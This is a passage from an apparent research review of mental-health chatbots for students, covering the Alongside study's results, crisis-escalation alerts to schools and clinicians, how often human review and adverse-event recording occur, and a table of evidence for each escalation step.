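| Completed the first questionnaires | 1,114 |
| Of those, had at least one chat after the introductory session | 301 |
| Of those, gave full answers on distress at the start and after one month | 43 |
| Gave full answers on distress at the start and after three months | 85 |

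The main measure was a ten-question distress scale scored from 0 to 40. Among the 43 students, the average fell from 14.3 to 12.4 after one month, a small improvement that chance would rarely produce. Among the 85, it fell from 14.7 to 14.1 after three months, which could easily be chance. Ten of the 85 had improved by a clinically meaningful amount, and nine had got worse by as much.

Students who started with high distress did better, with their average distress score falling from 21.0 to 17.7 over three months. But there were only 42 of them, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and people with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time even without treatment. In the whole group, depression, anxiety and loneliness did not clearly change, although hopelessness had fallen slightly by three months. Students also did not come to expect more from therapy, which does not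 support the hope that the app leads them towards human help.

The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how these students would have fared without the chatbot. The three-month questionnaire coincided with state tests in Texas, which may have raised distress and hidden a benefit. Alongside funded the research and collected the data, and two of its employees helped choose the questions and write the paper. Researchers at Northwestern University analyzed the data and published the disappointing results along with the good ones.

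The study reports as a limitation that escalation notices overwhelmed the counsellors at one school. A student who agreed with the questionnaire statement "I have thought about harming myself" triggered an immediate notice to the school with her name. More than 36% of students at this school agreed, and the number of notices made the school hesitant to promote the later questionnaires. If 200 students there had answered, the counsellors would have received at least 72 notices, which would have taken 54 hours to handle at 45 minutes each. A school can prevent this by giving the questionnaire to one class at a time and waiting until someone has spoken to every student in that class before starting the next.

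According to the paper, when the software detected danger in a chat, the chatbot asked the student whether it had understood correctly. If she said yes, the school automatically received a message. If she said no, someone on Alongside's clinical team checked the chat within 24 hours. Checking denials is much better than ignoring them, as Wysa's app did, but a frightened student who tapped "no" at 9 p.m. might have waited until the next evening for that check. Cohen and colleagues do not report how many alerts the chats triggered, how fast schools responded or what happened to the students.

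#### The company's own numbers

Most of these students used the app very little, according to Alongside's logs. Those who answered after three months had, on average, opened it about four times and chatted for a total of 18 minutes. The number of chats did not predict whether a student's distress changed.

The logs also show why companies' claims about reach need care. At these schools, 2,804 students had signed in to Alongside, but among those who completed the first questionnaires, only 27% ever had a chat after the introductory session, which teachers led in class. The same caution applies to the roughly 200 schools that use Alongside and the 6 million users that Wysa claims, because such figures count people who could have written to a chatbot, whether or not they did. To judge whether its service works, a district would need to know how many students wrote something serious, how many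 of those students were reached by a person, and how they were doing a month later.

### How common human review is

The arrangements in the Sona and Therabot studies are unusual. Of the 21 chatbots in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, seven had continuing human involvement while people used them. This ranged from clinicians supervising every reply to researchers only keeping in touch with participants. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring.

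Crisis procedures were more common but often limited. Most referred users to a helpline or an emergency service, and in some studies they consisted only of a general instruction to seek help in an emergency. One chatbot, Clare, also blocked the user from continuing. Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot, used software to flag messages for suicide risk and human moderators to read them, which is closer to what a school needs. HopeBot, which screened for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance.

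Records of harm were rarer still. Only two of the 21 studies, the Therabot and Woebot trials, had a formal process for recording adverse events, and none defined what would count as an adverse event involving a generative chatbot. Without a shared definition, accounts of the Therabot trial conflict. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* says that it had no adverse events, while Olisaeloka and colleagues count the inappropriate medical advice as one kind. A school that reads "no adverse events" in a brochure would therefore need to ask what the trial counted as one.

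The review covers studies published up to July 2025, so it leaves out Sona. Commercial products also seldom appear in journals. None of the 21 studies names schoolchildren as its users. A few took place in countries with few clinicians, including Kenya, but the Kenyan study only described the design of an app for university students.

### The evidence for each link

The table lists the best evidence for each of the five links of escalation, including studies from earlier sections. No study of adolescents or of a poorer country has followed alerts through all five links. In some cells, the nearest evidence comes from a forum, a hospital or a maternity service.

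| Link | Adults | Adolescents | Low-resource settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Strong on benchmarks. In real chats, Ash's classifier caught at most 85% of the risky conversations that researchers found | Supportiv's classifier, whose users include many teenagers, caught 87.5% of the cases moderators identified. Testers posing as teenagers found serious misses in school and consumer apps | Noora Health's software found 81% of emergencies in test messages, all of them medical |
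| Notify | Sona's researchers recorded no lost alerts among 365 | Simulated cases only, with no failure rate for real alerts | No delivery rate for a mental health chatbot |
| Acknowledge | Cerebral's specialists typically reviewed an alert within a minute of its appearance. Sona's clinicians started calling after a median of 5 to 7 minutes | On an Australian forum for people aged 14 to 25, moderators took a median of 29 minutes to answer crisis messages and never answered almost one in five | Accounts of Jacaranda Health's night cover conflict. Questionnaire alerts overwhelmed counsellors at one of the Alongside schools |
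| Make contact | Sona's clinicians reached 31% of alerted people in one phase and 42% in the other | Single cases, such as Phillips's, and test accounts with a "parent" ready to answer | No contact rate, though Jacaranda's nurses phone women in urgent cases |
| Take over care | 15 of 172 alerted Sona users made a safety plan, and nobody measured whether escalation made people safer | Nothing after a chatbot alert. In one emergency department trial, family sessions raised follow-up care from 76% to 92% | Jacaranda's service had no clear effect on whether women sought care for danger signs |
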